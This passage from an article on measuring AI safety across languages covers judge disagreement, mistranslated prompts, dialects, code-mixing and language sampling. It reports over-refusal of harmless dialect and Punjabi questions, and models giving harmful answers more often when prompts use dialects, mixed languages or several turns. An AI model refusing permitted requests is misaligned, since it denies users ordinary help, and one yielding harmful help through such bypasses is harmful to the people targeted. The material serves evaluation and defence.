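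The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* compares the grades that GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same 9,450 answers. The three judges disagreed on 16 percent of the Javanese answers, 9.5 percent of the English ones and 7.3 percent of the Italian ones. GPT-4o-mini's unsafe-response rate was 6.6 percent when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 9.7 percent when Claude was. If one study used GPT-5.2 to judge Javanese answers and another used Claude to judge Italian ones, a three-point gap between their results would be very weak evidence that the languages differ.

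Few researchers guard against this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers from computational linguistics venues and found that most relied on a single judge and only one paper combined the verdicts of several.

These errors are hard to spot in the scores. In its summary of the joint test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute wrote that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages. Native speakers found the discrepancies, especially in Telugu and Farsi, when they read the answers.

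### Prompts that lose their meaning

The joint test also found prompts whose meaning had changed in translation. In one Malay prompt, the word for forging became the word for copying, which sounds much more innocent. The Telugu team worked from English versions of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* measured how much translation errors matter overall by comparing translation quality with τ, the term in its equation for how much harder a prompt is in one language than the other terms predict. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality explains only about 1 percent of the variation in τ (0.10² = 0.01).

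They also asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translated prompts from MultiJail. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although native speakers had supposedly translated the whole benchmark. The average τ was 0.58 for the 40 worst translations and 0.13 for the good ones. But those 40 raise the average τ across all 945 prompts by only about 0.02, so they hardly change a language's overall rate.

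Six of the 50 largest gaps on individual prompts involved severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. One Bengali translation turned illegal drugs into medicine. Another turned a slang term for starting a car without its key into warming the car up, and the models gave safe answers to that prompt only 43 percent of the time. The softer wording seems to have made the language look less safe, perhaps because the models answered a request that sounded innocent and the judge still identified a harmful purpose.

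I would be cautious about applying the 1 percent figure to other languages. It comes from automatic measures of translation quality, which agreed poorly with the native speakers' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. A noisy measure of quality makes the effect of quality look smaller than it is. The native speakers' ratings correlated even less with τ (−0.01), though, so translation was probably a minor factor in those three languages. But no native speaker rated the prompts in Javanese or Swahili, the two languages with the largest shares of unusually hard prompts.

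Having a language model check the translations isn't a full solution either. Zhou and colleagues used one to check whether each of their prompts had kept its original intent, and it marked 24 unchanged English prompts about copyright as having lost theirs.

### Confused answers that count as safe

A model may also misunderstand a prompt that is well translated. In the joint test, one model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 percent entirely in Mandarin. Even in Japanese, 62 percent of the answers to AILuminate prompts were in English.

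An English answer to a Telugu prompt can be a good refusal, but the grader marked many Telugu answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The Telugu team points out that the most appropriate response to most of these prompts would have been to admit not understanding the language, which the models rarely did.

Volunteers in a community project run by Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, gave such answers a category of their own. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* (2026) describes tests of Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, with harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The judge could label an answer as "confused" if it was incoherent, in the wrong language, or treated the prompt as something to translate. For the original model, the results were roughly these:

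| | Refused | Confused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Safe or unsafe only | 96% safe (both columns) | – | 4% |

The volunteers worry that a later model may understand the prompts that confused this one and respond to each with either a refusal or harmful help, though they don't claim that the confused answers themselves are unsafe. If the later model refused all of these prompts, the unsafe-response rate would stay at 4 percent, and if it refused none, the rate would rise to 34 percent. If its responses split in the same proportions as the current model's answers that weren't confused, the rate would be about 6 percent. The 96 percent is therefore accurate for this model, but it is weak evidence of how well the model's safety training would work if the model understood more.

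In versions of the model that the volunteers trained further on harmful English examples, about 44 to 45 percent of the answers were confused. The project is unfinished, and they haven't yet reported how often people agree with the judge about which answers are confused.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found far less confusion. The Grok models seemed surprisingly safe in low-resource languages, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check their answers for signs of incomprehension. The overall rate was 2.2 percent, which appears to cover the three low-resource languages. The counts come to 4.0 percent in Javanese, 1.8 in Swahili, 0.7 in Bengali and 0.6 in English. Grok presumably understands English, so the 0.6 percent may be mostly false alarms. Excluding the answers that showed incomprehension, along with blocked requests, raised the unsafe-response rate in Javanese only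 from 15.4 to 16.1 percent.

Much of the difference between 2.2 and 30 percent probably comes from the models and prompts. Grok is a large commercial model, Tiny Aya is small, and mixed-language prompts are harder to follow. The definitions also differ. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count an answer as genuine if it engaged with the content at all, even in the wrong language. Some answers that the Cohere volunteers called confused would have counted as genuine under those instructions.

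Zhou and colleagues note that an older study, *The Language Barrier*, dealt with this by reporting how many answers were relevant, and then how many of the relevant ones were harmful. For Tiny Aya, those figures would be 70 percent and about 6 percent.

Answers cut short by a token limit cause a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues found that with a limit of 1,024 tokens, a model's answers broke off 10 percent of the time, and this rate varied by 6.8 percentage points depending on which parts of the prompt were in which language. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Gemini's answers broke off only 0.8 percent of the time. In languages that need many tokens per word, more answers may break off before they reach the harmful part.

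### The same prompt, asked again

Even with perfect translations and a perfect judge, the rate can change between runs. It varies more when more prompts are borderline, and low-resource languages have more of these.

Imagine testing a model on 100 prompts in English and Javanese. In English, it always gives an unsafe answer to 10 of the prompts and never to the other 90. In Javanese, it gives an unsafe answer a quarter of the time to each of 40 prompts and never to the other 60. The true rate of unsafe answers is 10 percent in both languages. Every English run gives exactly 10 percent, but a single Javanese run could easily give anything from 5 to 15 percent. The average of ten Javanese runs would usually fall between 8 and 12 percent.

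More runs also show how many prompts would produce an unsafe answer if a user kept asking. Over ten tries, a user would get at least one unsafe answer to 10 of the English prompts and to about 38 of the Javanese ones. If users can ask again, Javanese is much less safe than English, even though the two languages have the same average rate of unsafe answers.

The researchers who tested 61 configurations chose ten runs after simulating results driven by a single factor, how safe each model is. One common pattern explained only 24 percent of the variation with a single run, compared with 73 percent with ten. The joint test's consistency checks don't establish whether results in its low-resource languages are stable, because the institutes ran the checks in English, Japanese and Mandarin, where answers are likely to be more stable than in Telugu. The prompts that fail can also change from run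 to run even when the total number of failures stays the same.

### How both studies can be right

The joint test suggests that judges are often unreliable outside English, while the study of 61 configurations found high agreement between people and its judge. Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap. The institutes finished their tests by February 2025 with a judge they chose partly for its low cost, while the larger study used GPT-5.2, which is much newer. The institutes also tested models that often answered in the wrong language, whereas only 0.7 percent of the answers in the larger study were missing or invalid.

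The answers in the larger study were also easier to grade, because most either clearly refused or fully complied. The judge in the joint test had the most trouble with answers that warned the user and then helped.

However, the larger study's human check is weaker than the study's size suggests. It covered only 30 answers per language, so one disputed answer can noticeably change the result. Native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the researchers used Google Translate for the other languages. The perfect agreement in Swahili was therefore between GPT-5.2 and people reading a machine translation. Average kappa was about 0.75 in the three languages with native speakers and 0.91 in the six with machine translation. The samples are small, but the gap is consistent with translation removing some of the details that make an answer hard to grade.

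The two studies support trusting a strong judge to grade clear answers from a fluent model. Neither shows that such a judge works well in a language like Javanese, because no native speaker checked a judge's grades in such a language.

Measurement error matters more for small differences than for large ones. A few percent of confused answers or bad translations can't explain the Grok models' gap of nearly 10 points between English and Bengali. A difference of two or three points between languages is much less certain, since changing the judge can shift a rate by that much.

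### The minimum checks for a low-resource language

A native speaker should read the prompts before anyone runs the test. This is manageable for a few hundred prompts. If there are too many, they can read a random sample and, after the test, every prompt whose result differs sharply from the English one, because severe mistranslations are likely to be among them.

The judge needs a third label, besides refusal and unsafe, for answers that are confused, irrelevant or cut off. The evaluator should report the share of these answers alongside the other two. Answers in the wrong language are worth counting separately, because some of them are clear refusals or clearly harmful.

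A native speaker also has to grade some answers without seeing the judge's verdict, mostly ones the judge called safe, because that is where the Japanese errors were. Suppose the judge labels 15 of 300 answers as unsafe, or 5 percent. A native speaker grades all 15 and confirms 12, then grades a random 100 of the other 285 and finds 6 unsafe answers. The estimated total is 12 + 285 × 0.06, or about 29 unsafe answers, which is nearly 10 percent. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, but 115 human labels were enough to show that the judge's figure was too low, at about half the estimated rate.

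The evaluator should run each prompt several times, which requires no new translations. Ten runs are better than three, but even three will show whether the rate is stable. The evaluator should also set a generous length limit for the answers.

English needs the same checks. If a native speaker finds unsafe answers that the judge missed in Swahili, and nobody looks for them in English, the extra scrutiny will make the model look less safe in Swahili.

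If no native speaker is available, a test can still help find prompts and languages that deserve a closer look, but its rate shouldn't go in a table next to rates that people have checked.

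## What does a list of standard languages leave out?

Arabic safety tests are usually written in Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in schools and newspapers, but people mostly talk and text in regional varieties, some of them very different from the standard. A benchmark that includes Arabic and Hindi may also contain nothing specific to Iraq or India. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes multilingual weaknesses, where a dialect, a script or a mixture of languages changes how a model behaves, from multicultural weaknesses, where local norms, laws or institutions change what counts as harmful.

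### Dialects and creoles

The word *hassa* means "now" in Iraqi Arabic, and asking what it means is harmless. But one recent model with extra safety measures consistently refused some questions about everyday Iraqi words as policy violations, although it answered every question in standard Arabic. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) found this by testing 27 systems on 340 questions written by native speakers, 265 in the Iraqi part and 75 in the standard Arabic part.

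Each system scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi part than on the standard Arabic part. Dialect explains only part of this gap, because the two parts contain different questions and the Iraqi one also covers local knowledge and official letters. The scores measure ability rather than safety, since people had not yet graded the safety answers. Still, good results in standard Arabic are weak evidence about Iraqi Arabic. Two models built for Arabic even scored lower on the Iraqi part than a general model of similar size.

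Dialects cause problems in English too, even though it has abundant data. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect, so some of the bias came from the labels used to train the classifiers.

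A dialect can also make refusals rarer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the odds of refusal were 99.88 percent lower for prompts in African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, than for prompts that stated the user's identity. The paper concludes that dialect bypasses safety training, but much of the difference may come from models being too cautious about identity words, since the comparison is not with prompts in standard English.

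Creoles are easy to overlook because they can resemble a language already on the list. "How you dey?" is Nigerian Pidgin for "How are you?", and an English speaker can nearly guess its meaning. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) found that four of six models gave unsafe answers more often in Pidgin than in English. Testing every variety is hardly possible, though. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of dialect and the safety filters of image generators, mentions a collection of language tests that covers 281 varieties.

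### Hindi in Latin letters

Many Hindi speakers would text "kal milte hain" ("see you tomorrow") in Latin letters rather than Devanagari, the standard Hindi script. Neither Hindi in Latin letters nor Iraqi Arabic has a standard spelling, so spellings vary from person to person.

The Hindi hate-speech cases that Sabadin and colleagues used were all in Latin letters. Qwen3Guard's larger version ranked hateful messages without slurs above similar-looking harmless ones with an AUC of 0.84 in English but only 0.54 in romanised Hindi, barely better than chance. Native speakers labelling the Hindi cases reached 0.92 on a comparable measure. The larger version averaged 0.81 across nine other languages, compared with 0.65 for the smaller one, but both scored 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

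PolyGuard also scored 0.54, although Hindi is one of its training languages. The test had no Devanagari version, so it can't show how much of the problem is due to the script. Testing the same sentences in both scripts would show that without any new translations.

### Two languages in one sentence

An Indian office worker might write "Kal office mein meeting hai, please laptop le aana" ("There's a meeting at the office tomorrow, please bring your laptop"). This is called code-switching, and many bilingual people normally write this way.

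*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) compared single-language prompts with mixed-language ones on three small open models. A Phi model's rate of unsafe responses rose from 9 to 69 percent when the prompts mixed languages. The paper reports average increases of 56 percent for Mistral 7B and 23 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which appear to be percentage points.

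These effects are very large but may not be typical. When Cohere Labs' volunteers gave mixed prompts to Tiny Aya Global, which misinterpreted many of them, only about 4 percent of its answers were harmful. Prompts that researchers mix on purpose may also differ from what bilingual people write. A model's rates of harmful answers in English and Hindi still don't seem to determine its rate in a mixture of the two.

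### Harms that belong to a place

English prompts translated into other languages can request insults about women, but they are unlikely to mention caste or a rumour about a Nigerian election. *IndicSafe* includes local subjects because its prompts draw on South Asian news, online forums and Indian law. Local law partly determines what counts as a harmful request. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help.

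*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) introduced the Aya red-teaming dataset, which separates global harms from local ones. Paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino helped build it. They labelled a harm as global if people everywhere would recognise it, and as local if fully understanding it requires knowing a culture or its history. A threat of violence would normally be global, while an insult that refers to an old regional conflict would be local. A benchmark translated from English will mostly contain global harms, plus some that are local to the United States.

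### What Singapore's exercise found

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency, ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology travelled to Singapore from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in the answers of four models. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

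The experts first agreed on the biases that mattered most in each country. Five countries included prejudice about where people come from, India added caste, and South Korea added physical appearance. Participants then wrote prompts as ordinary users, in English and in their regional language, and flagged biased answers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers flagged in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged online.

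In the in-person round, 86 percent of the accepted cases took only one prompt. Questions that invited a compliment, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. A test that looks only for hostile language would miss these questions.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 percent of the accepted cases. This figure counts successes but not attempts, so it isn't a failure rate. If participants also wrote 69.4 percent of their prompts in regional languages, the models were equally biased in English and regional languages. IMDA warns that participants' language skills influenced the split. The exercise is much stronger evidence that these stereotypes are easy to elicit than that models are worse outside English. IMDA's follow-up, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 countries, but it won't settle the question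 because it examined leaks of sensitive data instead.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu and colleagues measured rates directly, using 400 harmful prompts. They wrote 228 about situations in Nigeria and adapted the other 172 from existing English datasets, for example by substituting Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups. The set has 100 prompts each on hate and abuse, dangerous instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes.

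The prompts were originally in English. A native speaker translated them into Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba. Six models answered every prompt in all three languages. Two native speakers per language graded 30 percent of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language, and a third person resolved disagreements. The graders judged whether an answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the prompt.

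| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Pidgin | Unsafe, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

According to the abstract, rates rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. This is true of Pidgin, but in Yoruba rates rose for only two of the six models. With 120 answers, a rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so GPT-4o Mini's small increase in Pidgin could be due to chance, but its increase in Yoruba is far too large for that.

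Qwen3 has the lowest rate in the table, 1 percent in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 percent of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1 percent of them. Gemini's 6 percent is more meaningful because Gemini understood nearly all the prompts and refused more than half. *AfriGuard* (Azime, 2026), a dataset for ten African languages and English, likewise reports that models often fail to help with unsafe prompts because their answers are linguistically inadequate, not because they refuse.

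The comprehension figures may be too low where models refused many prompts. The graders decided that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47 percent of them, and the graders may have counted short refusals as showing no understanding. This matters less in Yoruba, where every model except Gemini refused at most 1 percent of the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11 percent of the Yoruba prompts but showed understanding of only 8 percent, so a model can apparently produce harmful text without understanding the request.

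In Pidgin, the models gave unsafe answers to 44 percent of the prompts about stereotypes and 27 percent of those asking for dangerous instructions. Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safety filters are less effective against culturally framed harm. That fits the results from Singapore, but the standards for judging answers also differed between the two categories. A flattering generalisation about an ethnic group counted as harmful, while dangerous instructions counted only if they included steps someone could act on.

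The six models are several generations old, and newer ones may understand Yoruba much better.

### Harmless speech that gets refused or removed

All 400 prompts were harmful, so the study couldn't measure over-refusal. *IndicSafe* could, because it includes harmless prompts, and Mistral 7B refused most of them in Punjabi. A test with only harmful prompts would have made those refusals look like good safety training. The refusals of questions about Iraqi words are even harder to find, because a test would need harmless prompts in the dialect.

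For guard models, the equivalent mistake is flagging a harmless message, which a platform might then remove. Sabadin and colleagues used harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as ones that quote an insult in order to criticise it. These are deliberately difficult, so the error rates would be lower for ordinary messages. The table compares them with hateful messages that contain no slurs:

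| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 1% | 26% | 9% |
| Arabic | 69% | 16% | 29% | 63% |
| Romanised Hindi | 57% | 40% | 20% | 77% |

PolyGuard detects hateful messages in English very well, but it also flags many harmless ones. It does worse in Arabic on both measures, missing more hateful messages and flagging more harmless ones.

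Reporting only the results for harmless messages would be just as misleading, because a system that can barely process a language will rarely flag anything in it. Qwen3Guard flags the fewest harmless messages in romanised Hindi, so Hindi speakers would seem to be treated best, but it misses 77 percent of the hateful messages in that language.

The people most affected are often the usual targets of abuse. In an earlier test that Sabadin and colleagues cite, four systems correctly recognised only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless uses of slurs that a community has reclaimed.

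### Native prompts or translated ones?

Instead of translating prompts, evaluators could have native speakers write them all. Alseelawi and Aljumaily did so for Iraqi Arabic, arguing that a translated question measures the translator's wording rather than the language people speak. Translated prompts may also make models look safer than they are. Ning and colleagues cite research in which models responded with more toxicity to naturally occurring toxic text than to translated text.

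But only translated prompts allow a direct comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4 percent of a set of English prompts, 4 percent of their Swahili translations, and 10 percent of a set of prompts written by Kenyans in Swahili. The translations show that switching to Swahili doesn't change how often the model answers the same requests unsafely. The model does noticeably worse on the Kenyan prompts, which represent what people in Kenya might ask, but the results can't show why, because those prompts may simply be harder.

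Translating the Kenyan prompts into English would help explain the gap. If the model still gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of them, the cause is probably their subject or severity. If the rate falls to 4 percent, the cause is probably the model's difficulty with Swahili. The Aya data would allow a similar test, since the native speakers also supplied English translations. This method would work badly for a slur with no English equivalent, which may lose its force in translation.

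Prompts can also have local content without native wording. The Nigerian prompts are about Nigeria and have the same meaning in all three languages, so they allow a fair comparison on local subjects. But because they were first written in English, they are likely to miss harms that someone would express only in Yoruba, for instance through a proverb.

LinguaSafe combines translated, adapted and native prompts to try to answer both questions. Translation keeps the request the same across languages. Ning and colleagues adapted prompts by changing names, addresses, currencies and idioms, so a request about dollars in Chicago might become one about ringgit in Kuala Lumpur. For the native prompts, they worked with native speakers to find culturally specific material. They consulted local laws for the prompts about crime. They also included harmless borderline prompts.

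The mixture has two weaknesses. The instructions for adapting a prompt allowed its harm to increase but not decrease, so an adapted Malay prompt may be more severe than the English original. Ning and colleagues also used two existing guard models to pick out harmful text from the native material they collected. If those models didn't recognise a local slur, the benchmark may have lost the kind of example that native data should provide.

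LinguaSafe's main scores also combine results from the three kinds of prompt, so a difference between the Malay and English scores may come from the prompts as well as the model. Distinguishing the two would require separate results for the translated prompts.

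## How should an evaluator put a language set together and report it?

Published advice on choosing test languages is recent and leaves most of the decisions open. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, wrote its July 2026 brief for tests of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. It recommends choosing languages by risk, using criteria that include the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in a region, and the chance that attackers will exploit weak coverage. These criteria can conflict, and the Forum doesn't say how to weight them. For example, an evaluator with room for one more language might choose Portuguese for its number of speakers or Twi for its low-resource status.

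Nobody can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests that developers may need three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, additional languages basic coverage, and low-resource languages a "minimum safety floor" and some research funding. The Forum doesn't define the floor or suggest how many languages belong in each tier. Its criteria also count low-resource status as a reason to test a language, yet its tiers put low-resource languages at the bottom. The Forum partly corrects this by recommending broader coverage for adversarial tests, because attackers can use a language that has hardly any ordinary users.

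The other source of advice is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced at a summit in February 2026. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian companies signed them. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, the companies agreed to evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and can choose which tools, benchmarks and AI systems to use. Mint's *AI Summit* gives nearly the same wording. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes a subset of under-represented languages, which would be a stronger promise.

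Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments as the first of their kind and call the requirement clear, though nonbinding. "Clear" seems generous, because under the wording reported in The Indian Express, a company could test its model's maths in Hindi and Spanish and plausibly say it had kept its promise. The companies also agreed to publish usage statistics by the next summit, but the news reports mention no deadline for the evaluations.

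Neither document gives a tested formula for choosing languages, so an evaluator has to combine the general advice with ordinary sampling methods, as in the following invented example.

### Twelve languages out of forty

A company offers an assistant in 40 languages and can pay for full tests in 12. A full test uses 300 prompts that a native speaker has checked, several runs of each prompt, and native speakers to grade a sample of the answers.

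The company wants to publish the average unsafe-response rate over its 40 languages, counting each language equally. It also wants to find languages with rates above 10 percent. The evaluator should write down both aims before choosing any languages, because estimating the average calls for a random draw, while finding the languages with high rates calls for deliberate choices.

Next, the evaluator lists the languages people can test. If nobody can grade answers in Lao, the claim covers only 39 languages, and the company should name Lao as the exception. The list should also specify varieties and scripts, since Hindi can be written in Devanagari or Latin letters. In this example, graders are available for all 40 languages.

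The evaluator then groups the languages by resource level, script and whether they were in the model's safety training. Three resource levels, seven scripts and two safety training categories would make 42 groups for only 40 languages, so the evaluator merges these into four groups of ten languages each. An outside evaluator who can't find out which languages were in the safety training would have to group by resource level and script alone.

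Before choosing the 12 languages, the evaluator screens all 40, using 100 machine-translated prompts per language and an LLM judge. The grading would cost about $3,000 at $77 per language, the price of GPT-4's labels in the study of made-up content. The evaluator uses the resulting rates only to pick languages for a full test.

Some languages will stand out only by chance. If the true rate were 5 percent everywhere, about one of the 40 languages would still produce ten or more unsafe answers. A second screen with new prompts can check for this before a full test, and takes less effort. Languages with many confused answers also deserve attention.

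In the example, Swahili produces 17 unsafe answers in the screen and a similar number in the repeat. Khmer produces only 3, but 40 of its answers are confused. The evaluator chooses both for a full test, along with English and Hindi, which have the most users. The other eight languages come from a random draw of two from what is left of each group. These are the results of the full tests:

| Group of ten languages | Chosen | Left in group | Drawn at random | Average of drawn |
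|---|---|---|---|---|
| In safety training | English 1%, Hindi 3% | 8 | 1%, 2% | 1.5% |
| Not in training, much data | – | 10 | 2%, 4% | 3% |
| Not in training, little data, Latin script | Swahili 20% | 9 | 4%, 8% | 6% |
| Not in training, little data, other scripts | Khmer 28% | 9 | 5%, 11% | 8% |

The average counts each chosen language once and uses the randomly drawn languages to represent all the languages left in their group. The chosen rates add up to 52. The groups add 8 × 1.5 + 10 × 3 + 9 × 6 + 9 × 8 = 168. The estimated average is (52 + 168) ÷ 40 = 5.5 percent.

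A plain average of the 12 tested languages would be 7.4 percent. This is too high because the evaluator picked two of them as likely to be weak. If the evaluator had instead added four popular languages from the safety training, the average would probably have been too low.

With only two random languages per group, the 95 percent interval around 5.5 percent is wide, from about 2 to 9 percent. The interval is valid only if the evaluator settles the chosen languages before the draw and doesn't redraw afterwards. Publishing the groups and the random seed (the number that lets others repeat a computer's draw) makes this easy to check. Choosing languages within each group by MaxMin would not give such an interval.

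The tests also found three languages above 10 percent. One of them was drawn at random from the last group, so some of the seven untested languages in that group may well be above 10 percent too.

The full tests also help check how reliable the screen is. The screen missed the problem in Khmer, where bad machine translations had confused the model. If it also missed problems in the eight random languages, its low rates in the 28 languages without a full test would be weak evidence that the model is safe in them.

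People can also write to the assistant in languages the company doesn't offer. For an adversarial test, the evaluator could add another 60 languages to the screen at little cost, in line with the Forum's advice on broader coverage.

### Why a fixed list loses its value

Suppose the company publishes its 12 languages and tests the same ones next year. Its engineers will try to fix the problems the test found, perhaps by doing safety training in those 12 languages. If the average rate in the 12 falls from 6 to 1 percent and the other 28 languages stay at 6, the published average falls by 5 points, but the average over all 40 falls by only 1.5 points, to 4.5 percent. The 12 languages no longer represent the rest, even though nobody cheated.

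The same happens with prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* took all its training prompts from the XSafety benchmark. The researchers used other benchmarks for testing, but XSafety is no longer a fair test of the models they trained. Translation spreads the problem, because most multilingual benchmarks come from older English ones. The Forum warns that if the English version has leaked into a model's training data, the translated versions may be compromised too, and that such leaks are harder to detect in other languages.

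The Forum recommends keeping test sets secret and regularly replacing test items. An evaluator can treat languages in the same way. In the example, the company could keep its four chosen languages every year and redraw the other eight from the remaining 36. If the engineers don't know which eight will come next, they have to improve safety in all 36 to be confident of a good result.

If the evaluator drew from all 36 languages each year, about 10 would still be untested after five years. The evaluator could cover all 36 in that time by excluding languages already tested, but then the engineers could work out which languages were left for the final year.

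Rotation makes it harder to compare results across years. If the average rises from 4 to 6 percent, the new draw may simply contain harder languages. The evaluator can check this by testing last year's model in the new languages too, which requires no further translation.

Secrecy only works if the people who train the model don't choose the test languages. A government AI safety institute could choose them instead. The Forum recommends such institutes as partners because they can bring native speakers together and provide secure facilities. The evaluator can publish the languages after each round and keep the prompts private. But every extra language involves more translators and graders, and perhaps an online translation service, any of which could leak the prompts.

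### Languages inside and outside the training

The self-distillation study illustrates why evaluators should report trained and untrained languages separately. In it, two copies of a model respond to the same harmful prompt. The teacher sees the prompt in both English and another language, with an instruction to reason in English. The student sees only the other-language version and learns to imitate the teacher, so nobody has to write model answers.

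The researchers trained models on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in all ten MultiJail languages. They also tried established methods, such as training on written safe answers or on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The failure rates in the table include both unsafe answers and invalid ones (irrelevant or unnatural text). The averages for trained and untrained languages are calculated from the study's results for each language. The self-distillation rows are for the "off-policy" version, in which the student learns from the teacher's answers.

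| Model | Extra training | All ten | Four trained | Six untrained | Swahili (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | None | 21.7% | 13.7% | 27.0% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Written safe answers | 17.1% | 4.9% | 25.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Self-distillation | 9.9% | 2.1% | 15.1% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 21.2% | 9.7% | 28.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer pairs (ORPO) | 11.1% | 3.7% | 16.0% | 77.5% |
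| Llama 3 8B | Self-distillation | 2.9% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Training Qwen on written safe answers reduced failures by almost two thirds in the trained languages, but by only 7 percent in the untrained ones. The average failure rate across all ten languages fell from 21.7 to 17.1 percent, which looks like a modest general improvement.

Even the average for untrained languages hides large differences between them. Qwen's training carried over well to Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai, where its average failure rate fell from 11.8 to 4.8 percent, but in Javanese the rate rose from 19.7 to 35.9 percent. After training on answer pairs, Llama's failure rate fell from 39.4 to 1.3 percent in Javanese but rose in Swahili. Evaluators should therefore publish a rate for every language as well as the two averages.

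The trained languages, which include English and Chinese, had lower failure rates from the start, so comparing how much each group improved is fairer than comparing the final rates.

The failure rates also combine invalid answers with unsafe ones. After self-distillation, Qwen failed on 63.8 percent of the Swahili prompts, but it gave invalid answers to 57.1 percent of the prompts and unsafe answers to only 6.7 percent. The researchers found that the model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a valid answer in Swahili. A reader who saw only the total could easily conclude that the model gave harmful help to most Swahili speakers who asked for it.

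### Many languages tested thinly or few tested well?

The company could have spent its whole budget on slightly better screens in all 40 languages. The main argument for this is that it is hard to guess which languages are weak. The same training made Llama much safer in Javanese and less safe in Swahili, so an evaluator who tested only one would have been badly wrong about the other. Two other arguments are that attackers can look for the weakest language themselves and that an average over more languages is usually more precise.

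Extra languages can't correct an error that affects all of them, such as a judge that misses half of the unsafe answers. Simple tests also miss failures that take more effort to find. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 re-test of commercial models in low-resource African languages. Single translated prompts mostly no longer got harmful answers, but conversations with several turns still did roughly 42 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model and language. Testing only with single prompts would have made these models look much safer than they were.

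For the risks in the Forum's brief, graders need to be experts in biology or computer security as well as native speakers. Few people are both, so testing 40 languages well may be impossible at any price. A company might also advertise the number of languages it tested and leave out how little it did in each. Onuoha and colleagues found this problem when they audited individual language slices.

Less thorough tests in many languages are therefore better for finding problems, but careful tests in fewer languages give a more reliable rate to publish. Most evaluators can screen many languages anyway, so the harder choice is how to divide the native speakers' time.

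How to divide the budget depends on how much a model's rates differ between languages. If they vary by only a point or two, as they may in some of the strongest recent models, testing 12 languages probably gives enough information about the other 28, and the evaluator should spend any extra money on harder prompts and longer conversations. If one language can have a rate of 28 percent while most are near 5 percent, the evaluator should instead have native speakers check the screen in more languages, even if that leaves money for only eight or nine full tests.

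### What to report

The Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, type of harm and method of getting unsafe answers, and for dialects and scripts where they matter. It also recommends reporting how much graders disagreed, and advises against combining the results into one score. Onuoha and colleagues recommend a table listing the size, origin and quality checks for each language's part of a dataset. They suggest that conferences consider requiring this table from every dataset paper that claims multilingual coverage.

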